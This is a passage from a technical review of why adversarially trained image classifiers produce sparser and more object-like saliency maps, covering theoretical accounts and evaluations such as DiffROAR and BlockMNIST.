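Adversarial training therefore acts approximately like ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient of the loss.

If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the error of the approximation is at most ½λ‖δ‖₂². For CIFAR-10 images, this limit is about 1.5λ at a budget of 8/255, 64 times higher than at 1/255. The approximation is therefore most reliable for small budgets. It also describes the gradient of the loss, where any term shared by all the logits cancels, so it can't guarantee a sparse saliency map for a single logit.

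If the penalty explained everything, adding it directly to the ordinary loss should work just as well, but when Gong and colleagues tried this, the maps lacked the intended structure. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss, though the approximation may also leave out something important. They also found that, with an ℓ∞ budget, training against a one-step attack gave sparser maps than training against a multi-step one. This favours the approximation, because the one-step attack is the exact worst case for a linear loss.

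### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues avoid the straight-line approximation by taking a limit. They consider two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose the output f(x) lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an image of class 0, the loss is f(x), and an attacker raises it to the largest value of f within the budget. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus that rise. For class 1, the attacker lowers f instead. Adversarial training then minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times a *total variation*:

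TV_ε(f) = E[ (largest harmful change in f within ε of x) / ε ]

For a linear function, this is exactly the dual norm of the weights. For other functions, it approaches the average dual norm of the gradient as ε shrinks. With an ℓ∞ budget, that average is E‖∇f(x)‖₁.

Lunk and colleagues study networks that minimise the sum of the ordinary loss, ε × TV_ε, and λ times a weight-decay term, which is half the sum of the squared weights. They let the number of training images n and the number of hidden units m grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. They then prove that some subsequence of the best networks converges to a solution of this problem:

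minimise E‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f], among all f with the lowest possible expected loss

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f], called the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest weight-decay penalty of any two-layer network of unlimited width that represents f. According to the theorem, among equally accurate classifiers, adversarial training selects one with low complexity and a gradient whose average ℓ1 norm is small. For a linear function, the quantity to minimise is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which resembles the *elastic net*, a standard penalty for obtaining sparse weights. For other functions, the researchers expect the gradient to be zero at many images and sparse at those near the decision boundary.

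They illustrate the selection with points in a square. In the inner part, both labels are equally likely, so every decision there is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary across this region. Training with an ℓ∞ budget produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry. Training with an ℓ2 budget produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

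The ℓ2 result follows from the penalty, because the boundary has to connect two opposite corners of the inner square and the diagonal is the shortest route. The ℓ∞ result follows less directly. The ℓ1 penalty measures a boundary by its horizontal plus its vertical extent, which is 2 for both the diagonal and a route along two sides. An ℓ1 penalty favours a strong feature over a weak one, but the two coordinates here are equally informative, so it favours neither. Something else, such as the weight decay or the finite budget, must have favoured the axis-parallel stretches.

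Several conditions limit what the theorem says about ordinary practice:

- Weight decay and the adversarial term must shrink at the same rate, so that α is neither zero nor infinite.
- The objective matches the usual adversarial training only for particular losses, and cross-entropy is not one of them.
- The budget must not shrink too fast. One condition is that (log n)^{3/2} / (ε√n) tends to zero. With ε = n^{−1/3}, which Lunk and colleagues give as an example, this quantity is still about 5 for a million images.
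- The proof covers two classes and one hidden layer, and it assumes that training finds the best weights, or very nearly so.

It also leaves out integrated gradients, which Lunk and colleagues name as future work. The penalty makes the gradient small at the training images, but integrated gradients also use gradients at darkened copies of an image. Even if every gradient along the path were sparse, their average may not be. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½). One-layer networks avoid this problem because all their gradients are parallel to w. There is still no proof of why integrated gradients also become sparser in deep networks.

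### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity with *Hoyer's index*, which for a gradient g with d entries is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

This measure is 0 if all the entries have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant doesn't change it, whereas another of their measures, the share of entries below a fixed threshold, rises whenever gradients get smaller overall.

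They first trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 with adversarial training and to 0.22 with the total-variation objective. The direction of the change fits the theory, but pure Gaussian noise also has an index of about 0.20, so these gradients are sparse only compared with the standard model's.

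They then tested deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In both, larger ℓ∞ budgets raised the Hoyer index of the gradients. Even a small budget, which left accuracy close to that of ordinary training, made the gradients sparser and lowered their ℓ1 norm. Most gradient entries in the robust ImageNet model were very close to zero rather than exactly zero.

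The most informative tests varied one factor at a time on CIFAR-10. Stronger weight decay without adversarial training hardly changed the sparsity index. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget made the network more robust and changed the ℓ1 norm of its gradients, but the index stayed about the same, falling slightly as the budget grew. Robustness alone therefore does not produce sparse gradients, and the shape of the budget matters, as the theory predicts. The cleaner maps that Margeloiu and colleagues obtained with ℓ2 budgets on skin lesions need a different explanation.

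Some of the results go beyond the theorem. The theorem describes the limit as the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero together, but in the experiments the weight decay stayed fixed and sparsity increased with the budget. The maps were also sparser for wrong classes. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust models' gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" had more structure and less noise than the standard model's, although the penalty directly restricts only the gradient for the correct class.

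### Choosing the structure of the map

If an ℓ∞ budget leads to an ℓ1 penalty, other restrictions on the attack should lead to other penalties. Gong and colleagues use this to design maps. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a cost h(δ) for each perturbation, and training minimises

max over δ of [L(x + δ) − h(δ)] ≈ L(x) + h\*(∇ₓL(x))

The function h\* is the *Fenchel conjugate* of h, defined as h\*(g) = max over δ of [g·δ − h(δ)]. One can start from the desired penalty on the gradient and work backwards to the attack that produces it:

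| Attack | Penalty on the gradient g | Intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Each value may change by at most ε | ε‖g‖₁ | Few pixels |
| The change to each patch may have an ℓ2 length of at most ε | ε × the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of g in each patch | Few connected patches |
| Changes up to ε₁ are free, and an excess of e costs e²/(4ε₂) | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² | Few pixels, with a more stable pattern |
| A change δᵢ costs δᵢ²/(4εaᵢ), where aᵢ is large if experts ignore pixel i | ε × Σ aᵢgᵢ² | Pixels that experts look at |

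In the last row, changes to ignored pixels count little toward the attacker's limit, so the attacker relies on them heavily and the network learns not to respond to them.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette with the first three attacks. Besides the Gini index, they report DiffROAR, which compares how much class information the images retain when the lowest-ranked pixels are missing and when the highest-ranked ones are. A higher score means a better ranking. The table shows a selection of their settings:

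| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.47 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 0.57 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.57 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

The ℓ1 penalty gave the sparsest maps, as the theory predicts. The patch penalty raised the Gini index much less because it doesn't favour individual pixels. With the ℓ1 penalty, the Gini index kept rising as ε increased while DiffROAR and accuracy fell, so more sparsity did not mean a better ranking.

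A test on artificial images with known relevant regions suggests that the penalty in ℓ1 training suppresses less important evidence along with noise. One region of each image showed where the object was, and another contained the features that determined its class. When only the class-determining region counted as relevant, ℓ1 training raised the share of relevant pixels that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%, and the share of highlighted pixels that were relevant from 16% to 31%. But when the object's location also counted, the maps highlighted less of the relevant area than the standard model's maps did.

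Gong and colleagues also argue that training preserves fidelity better than editing a map afterwards. In one example, removing small values from a standard model's map raised its Gini index from 0.42 to 0.72 but cut its fidelity score to 17%, while a map from elastic-net training had a Gini index of 0.70 and a fidelity score of 100%. The fidelity score measures agreement with the same model's plain gradient, so a plain gradient map gets 100% automatically. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the elastic-net model's map is a better explanation.

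For the expert-based penalty, the researchers used bird photographs with records of where experts had looked. As the penalty's coefficient rose from 0 to 5, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. Going slightly beyond the theory, the researchers also reversed the direction of the perturbation for the pixels that experts looked at most, because this strengthened the gradients there. The network does become more sensitive to the regions that experts examine, but because the training produces this match, it isn't independent evidence that the network has discovered the same cues.

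## Why do the maps of robust models resemble the object?

The ℓ1 penalty that accounts for sparse maps under an ℓ∞ budget can't be the main reason the maps of robust models resemble the object. A sparse map can have its bright pixels anywhere, so it need not look like the object. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget also makes the gradients look more like the object while hardly changing their sparsity.

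Researchers call gradients that resemble the object *perceptually aligned*. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term covers more than one observation. It can mean that a single gradient, plotted as a picture, outlines the object, or that following another class's gradient for many steps turns the photograph into a recognisable picture of that class. The second observation is less informative about saliency maps because it adds up hundreds of gradients.

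### Distance to the decision boundary

The *decision boundary* is the set of images at which a classifier switches from one class to another. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, suggest that gradients look more like the image when the image is further from this boundary. They measure a classifier's robustness at an image x by the distance ρ(x) to the nearest image with a different predicted class. They measure resemblance by the *alignment* between the image and the gradient of the predicted class's score S:

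α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖

This is the length of the image times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For images of a given length, it is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image.

For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of w·x, the distance to the decision boundary equals the alignment α(x). Changing the class requires shifting the score by |w·x|. An ℓ2 perturbation can shift it by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖ away. Since w is also the gradient of the score, this distance is α(x). With w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 2), both are 11/5 = 2.2. An image can be far from a linear classifier's boundary only if the classifier's weights resemble the image.

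The equality no longer holds when the score includes a constant term. Suppose we subtract 1 from both pixel values before classification, as a preprocessing step might. The image becomes (0, 1), and the same classifier's score becomes 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 7. The boundary is still 2.2 away, but the alignment falls to 4/5 = 0.8.

Deep networks contain many such constants, their biases. Etmann and colleagues prove that each logit of a ReLU network splits into two parts:

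S(x) = x·∇ₓS(x) + b·∇_b S(x)

Here b is the list of all the biases. Without biases, the second part is zero and a version of the linear result still holds. This version uses g, the gradient at x of the difference between the top logit and the nearest rival class's logit, to estimate the distance. With biases, the estimated distance can exceed the alignment by up to |β|/‖g‖, where β is the biases' contribution to the logit difference.

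To test the idea, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven levels of robustness. They made the networks robust with a penalty on the loss gradient rather than adversarial training. On both datasets, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, although alignment eventually levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, distance and alignment were closely correlated in an MNIST model, but the ImageNet models showed no visible correlation.

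The rise in the ImageNet median is weaker support than it seems. Before taking absolute values, the median alignment was about zero, so the gradient pointed against the image about as often as along it. A higher median after taking absolute values means only that the original values were more spread out. Etmann and colleagues attribute the missing correlation to the network's non-linearity. As the ImageNet models became more robust, alignment rose from less than 0.55 to almost 0.85 of the upper limit on the estimated distance, which suggests that the models also became closer to linear.

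Alignment is also an imperfect measure of what people find informative. A gradient that copied the whole photograph would have the highest possible alignment without showing which parts mattered.

### Smooth boundaries

In a linear classifier, the weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of many flat pieces, and the gradient at an image describes only the linear region that contains the image. If the nearest piece of the boundary lies in another region, the gradient can be perpendicular to a plane that isn't part of the boundary.

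Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that robust models have smoother boundaries, so their gradients point more nearly along the *normals* of nearby boundaries, the directions perpendicular to them. Let x′ be the closest point on the boundary and n the normal there. If the saliency map changes by at most λ per unit of distance around the image, then

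‖n − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ λ × ‖x − x′‖

With λ = 0.5 and a boundary 0.2 away, the two vectors differ by at most 0.1. But adversarial training also moves the boundary further away, which raises this limit. The argument therefore holds only if the gradient becomes smoother faster than the distance grows.

On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 distance between the saliency map and the gradient at the nearest boundary point was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 1.61 for a model trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. These figures fit the explanation, but adversarial training also tends to shrink gradients, and the distance between two vectors falls when both get shorter. The angle between the two vectors would therefore be a better test.

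If normals make good maps, one could compute them for a standard model too. Wang and colleagues propose two ways of doing so:

1. Run several attacks on the image and keep the closest adversarial example, x′. Finding the truly closest one is too hard to compute for a large network.
2. For a *boundary-based saliency map*, take the gradient of the original class's logit at x′ instead of at x.
3. For *boundary-based integrated gradients* (BIG), compute integrated gradients with x′ as the baseline, which takes in the other boundary pieces nearby.

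With several classes, the exact normal is the gradient of the difference between two logits, so the gradient in step 2 can include a part that all the logits share and that doesn't affect the decision.

They compared the maps on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with a box drawn around the object. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell inside the box, and the share of the scores inside it that were positive:

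| Map | In the box, standard model | In the box, robust model | Positive, standard model | Positive, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-based saliency | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The second row is a problem for the explanation. If the robust model's saliency map were better because it approximates a boundary normal, moving to the standard model's boundary should bring much of the same gain. It brought none, while switching to the robust model raised the share in the box from 0.47 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary is not enough, and BIG does improve on integrated gradients for the standard model. But BIG on the standard model still scores lower than plain saliency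 on the robust one.

Part of BIG's advantage also comes from its arithmetic. For a linear score S = w·x, the closest boundary point lies along w, so the difference x − x′ is itself a multiple of w. BIG multiplies this difference by the slope, and pixel i gets

S × wᵢ² / ‖w‖²

For an image in the positive class, no score can be negative, and squaring the weights sharpens the contrast between pixels. With w = (3, 4), the two pixels get 36% and 64%, compared with 43% and 57% on a saliency map. A high share of positive scores therefore doesn't show that BIG has found more of the object. Unlike integrated gradients, though, BIG doesn't make a black dog disappear just because the baseline is black.

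### Insensitivity to unnatural changes

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers often model this part as a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A slight turn of a dog's head moves the photograph along the surface, while adding speckle mostly moves it off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues argue that gradients look like natural images when the model responds little to changes that move an image off the surface.

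They call a model *off-manifold robust* if the following ratio is small, where u is random noise and u_off is the part of it perpendicular to the surface:

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

For very small noise u, the output changes by ∇f·u. The average squared change is proportional to ‖∇f‖² for the full noise and to ‖∇f_off‖² for the perpendicular part. The ratio of the second to the first is therefore the perpendicular share of the squared gradient. If small changes off the surface don't affect a model's output, its gradients must lie along the surface. For example, if the surface is horizontal and the gradient is (3, 4), the perpendicular share is 16/25, or 64%. If training changes the gradient to (3, 1), the share falls to 10%, and following the gradient changes the image in an almost natural way.

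Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but it should reduce the part of the gradient that points off the surface more than the part that lies along it. The model needs to respond to changes along the surface to tell natural images apart, so removing that response would raise the training loss. Training can remove the response to changes off the surface without raising the loss, because that response does not help the model fit the data. For linear models with weight decay, the argument is exact because the weights end up as a combination of the training images. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

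A gradient that lies along the surface can still highlight the background, because natural changes can alter the background as well as the object. They therefore divide each image into a *signal*, which carries information about the class, and a *distractor*, which does not. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier is zero on the distractor. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, that gradient shows only the animal. If huskies usually appear on snow, the snow is part of the signal and should appear on the map.

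In their experiments on CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks with gradient penalties, with random smoothing and with ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As the strength grew, all three methods went through the same regimes:

| Regime | Response to changes off the surface | Response to changes along it | Accuracy | Gradients |
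|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Stronger than along the surface | Strong | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weaker than along the surface | Nearly unchanged | Still high | Most like the object |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Falling | Falling steeply | Less like the object |

"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible with perfect knowledge of the data. The resemblance peaked at moderate robustness and then declined, on CIFAR-10 and on a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet. That decline could explain why noise returned to the maps of skin lesions at the largest budgets.

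Srinivas and colleagues measured resemblance without human judges. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class, and compared this direction with the classifier's gradient using a similarity score based on another network's activations. The comparison also tests an older idea, that a logit behaves like a measure of how typical an image is. But the generator has to model backgrounds as well as objects, so this measure can give a lower score to a gradient that leaves out a distractor, even though the best classifier's gradient should leave it out.

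### Other routes to recognisable gradients

Adversarial training isn't necessary for recognisable gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used *randomised smoothing*, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image. The top class of this average provably stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, but no adversarial examples. Starting from a photograph, they followed the smoothed gradient of another class for 300 steps, up to an ℓ2 distance of 40, or about 26 brightness steps per colour value. The result took on visible features of the new class, while the same procedure on a standard network only made the photograph grainy. With more smoothing noise, the added features tended to form one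 coherent object instead of scattered pieces.

Their evidence is these pictures, not saliency maps. They followed a gradient averaged over 20 noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad, so the averaging might have produced the effect. Using a single noisy copy made the pictures only slightly less developed, which suggests that the trained weights matter too, although 300 noisy steps also average out much of the noise.

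A direct penalty on the gradient also works. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimised

L(x, y) + λ × ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²

on small images of digits and letters. They report that the penalty made the gradients easier to interpret. When they attacked the penalised model until it predicted a chosen digit, the altered image often looked like that digit. Its resistance was strongest against attacks designed for other models, and attacks designed for the penalised model itself still did considerable damage.

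*1-Lipschitz* networks are built so that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between those inputs. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. They report saliency maps with little noise that agree unusually well with human explanations on ImageNet. They also prove that the gradient gives both the direction of the transport and the direction of the nearest adversarial example. The smallest change that takes an image across the decision boundary therefore also moves it towards images of the other class.

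These results make it unlikely that recognisable gradients are specific to training on adversarial examples. But Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) write in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that work on small gradient norms neither promotes nor exhibits aligned gradients. Their claim conflicts with the results of Ross and Doshi-Velez and with the later measurements by Srinivas and colleagues, whose gradient penalty produced the same peak in resemblance as adversarial training.

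### Training for recognisable gradients directly

If robustness brings recognisable gradients, do recognisable gradients bring robustness? Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unaltered images only, and added a term that turns the gradient of each class's logit towards a target direction g:

L(x, y) + λ × Σ_c [1 − cos(∇S_c(x), g(x, c))]

The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so this term does not directly make gradients smaller. Most of the targets had the form g = r − x, which points from the image towards a representative r of class c. The representative was one arbitrary training image, the class average or the nearest neighbour in the class. A more elaborate target came from a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack:

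| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Towards one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Towards the nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Diffusion model's direction | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Raising λ made the gradients more recognisable and the model more robust. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 labelled training images, the diffusion target even outperformed ℓ2 adversarial training, scoring 66.0% to 46.0% under an ℓ2 attack.

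The gain is large, but it's less clear that recognisability caused it. Pointing every "horse" gradient at one arbitrary horse worked about as well as pointing it at the average horse. A simpler reading is that these targets make the classifier smoother. If a logit's gradient were exactly r − x everywhere, the logit would be

S_c(x) = −½‖x − r‖² + constant

This score measures closeness to a fixed template. The difference between two such logits has the gradient r₁ − r₂, which is the same for every image, so the boundary between the classes would be flat. The trained networks only approximate this, and the diffusion target's better results suggest that the target's content also matters.

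Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested the role of content with scrambled targets. They trained networks to match the saliency maps of another model, with a further penalty on the gradient's size. Some of the target maps came from an adversarially trained model, some came from a standard model, and some had their pixels shuffled. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

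| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 80/255 | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| Standard model's SmoothGrad maps | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
| Robust model's SmoothGrad maps, shuffled | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust model's saliency maps | 85.4 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| Robust model's SmoothGrad maps | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

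Shuffling a map's pixels keeps their values but destroys the image they form, and it also removed most of the gain in robustness. On MNIST, robustness fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the pixels, even though the gradients also became smaller. Small gradients alone therefore can't explain the gain.

The best targets came from a robust model, so the new network may just have copied that model's robustness. Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the target maps usually improved robustness further. On MNIST, under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, the network trained on smoothed maps reached 41.2% accuracy, compared with 32.1% for the model that supplied the maps. It did worse than that model on most other attacks. Ganz and colleagues consider any method with a robust teacher unsuitable for settling the question, and their own targets don't come from one.

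### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations can all be true of the same model. For example, in a linear classifier without a constant term, the gradient is always perpendicular to the decision boundary, and its alignment with the input increases with the input's distance from that boundary. In deep networks, the explanations make different predictions.

One difference between the two explanations concerns very robust models. If distance to the boundary produces the resemblance, pushing the boundary further away should keep improving it, whereas if insensitivity to unnatural changes produces it, the resemblance should decline once training also suppresses the response to natural changes. Srinivas and colleagues found that the resemblance peaks and then declines, which favours the second explanation. Their result doesn't directly contradict the steady rise that Etmann and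 colleagues saw on ImageNet, because Srinivas's team compared the gradient with a generator's output and Etmann's team compared it with the photograph itself.

If the smooth-boundary account is right, the normals to a standard model's decision boundary should also look like the object. The results for boundary-based saliency maps are evidence against this, although the attacks find the nearest boundary point only approximately. A jagged boundary might also have uninformative normals. Smoothness would then matter because it changes the normals, rather than because it helps the gradient match them.

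The accounts also differ about which parts of a photograph should stand out. One example is a photograph of a husky whose closest rival class is "wolf", against a background unrelated to the label. A gradient aligned with the whole image would reproduce the background too. A gradient perpendicular to the decision boundary would emphasise whatever separates huskies from wolves, and might leave out features they share. A gradient confined to the signal would leave the background blank.

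Srinivas and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by adding the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. They compared how strongly the models responded to noise on the digit and to noise on the letter. Both the standard and the robust model responded less to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for the robust model. This supports the signal account over one in which the gradient copies the image, but it doesn't test the boundary account, because the letter doesn't help to separate any two digits.

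## Do the cleaner maps show what the model relies on?

A map can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, as guided backpropagation shows. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested the usual assumption behind saliency maps, that pixels with larger gradients, ignoring the sign, matter more to the prediction. They found that standard models often violate this assumption and robust models mostly satisfy it. The evidence is clearest on artificial images, where the relevant pixels are known, and harder to interpret on photographs.

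### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, erases the pixels that a map ranks highest. Shah and colleagues extended it to compare both ends of the ranking, and called the result *DiffROAR*:

1. Train a standard or robust network, and compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit for every training and test image.
2. Rank the values in each image by the size of their gradients.
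3. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of the values in each image and sets the rest to zero. Make another that keeps only the bottom k%.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
5. Subtract one accuracy from the other, and average over five runs.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

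If the new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top fifth of the values and 50% with the bottom fifth, the score is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the values with the largest gradients carry less information about the class than those with the smallest.

Shah and colleagues used fully connected networks with two hidden layers for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST, and residual networks for the other two datasets. ImageNet-10 consists of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

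| Dataset | Standard model | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive at every k below 100% | Higher, by roughly 10 to 30 points at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No better than random for most k | Positive at every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative when k is below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative when k is below about 40% | Positive |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the standard model's ranking was therefore worse than useless for small k. Other architectures gave similar results. At k = 20%, standard DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and VGG-11 networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while adversarially trained versions (ℓ∞ budget 6/255) scored about 15. The pattern also held for loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so a term shared by all the logits can't explain the standard models' poor scores.

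Scores rose with the training budget on all four datasets. But Gong and colleagues found that DiffROAR fell on ImageNette as they strengthened the ℓ1 penalty, so a larger budget doesn't always give a better ranking.

### What retraining measures

Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a retrained network, which may not use the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues assume that it does, and cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features. But comparing standard and robust models only makes sense if training can change what an architecture learns, in which case the retrained networks can't be good stand-ins for both kinds of model.

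Suppose a standard model relies on a faint texture that covers the whole image, and its map correctly marks the pixels that matter most. When only a scattered fifth of the values remain, a new network may fail to recognise the texture, and the correct map gets a low score. A robust model's map is more likely to preserve outlines, which almost any network can learn to use. Shah and colleagues also point out that the test fails when features are fully redundant. If every pixel alone is enough to identify the class, all rankings do equally well.

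Shah and colleagues also ran the test without retraining, even though this meant testing the models on unfamiliar images. Among the residual networks, standard models again violated the assumption and robust ones satisfied it. Among the fully connected networks, both kinds of model satisfied it, so the evidence against standard models is stronger for residual networks.

The shape of the mask can also reveal the class, as Rong and colleagues showed. Replacing the missing values with random noise instead of zeros did not change the DiffROAR results on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't rule out this problem, because noise can reveal an outline too. The score at k = 50% is less vulnerable because the top and bottom masks are exact complements. Their shapes contain the same information, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the pixel values. The robust fully connected networks still had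 positive scores at k = 50%.

Smoother gradients are another possible confounder and could explain some of the robust models' advantage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurring or pooling an attribution map changes its ROAR score, even though this adds no information about the model. ROAD fills in the missing pixels, but its scores are still sensitive to this smoothing.

Newer benchmarks avoid leaks through the mask. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) uses masks that don't depend on the image or its class, so their shape can't reveal the label. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* plants a trigger in an image, then replaces the highlighted pixels with those of the clean original to test whether the map highlights the trigger.

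### Images with a known answer

Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, *BlockMNIST*, in which they knew which pixels carried information about the class. Each image has two 28 by 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the *null block*, always contains the same square pattern of lines. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

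Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the null block almost never changed the predicted class, so a map of what decided the prediction should highlight the digit. The standard networks' saliency maps highlighted both blocks, while the maps of networks with ℓ2 adversarial training highlighted only the digit. The result was the same in experiments with 2s and 4s, with 3s and 7s, and with all ten digits.

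They suggest the cause is *feature leakage*, in which a map highlights an image's own informative features and also the places where other images have theirs. Half the images have their digit in the top block, so the network has to respond to strokes there, even when a particular image has its digit at the bottom.

To test this idea, the researchers trained standard networks on a version with the digit always at the top. The saliency maps now highlighted only the digit. Accuracy fell to about 55% when the researchers moved the digits to the bottom block, so these networks had not learned to recognise digits there. The researchers also ruled out random patterns left over from the initial weights, at least on the four benchmarks. Gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

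### Why a standard network leaks

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify every example correctly with the score

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If x₃ = 1, only x₃ contributes to the score, but the gradient is 1 for all five numbers. The saliency map describes the model's sensitivity correctly, since raising x₁ would have the same effect as raising x₃. It is misleading only if read as an explanation of why this input got its score.

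Shah and colleagues prove a more general result for data made of d blocks. The signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks, and every block contains a little noise, of size less than 1/(10d). They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. An earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach shows that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it reaches a *max-margin classifier*, which makes the smallest margin over the data as large as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier with these properties for every input:

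- The gradient has the same non-zero size in each of the first d/2 blocks.
- The gradient is zero in the other d/2 blocks.

The map therefore shows where the signal can appear in the dataset, but not where it appears in this input. The theorem doesn't show that every max-margin classifier behaves this way, and it covers only one hidden layer.

An ℓ∞ attack shows why a robust network needs a different rule. With a budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower x₃ from 1 to 0.65 and the other four numbers from 0 to −0.35. The simple sum becomes 0.65 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.75, which gives the wrong class. A network can resist the attack by ignoring small values:

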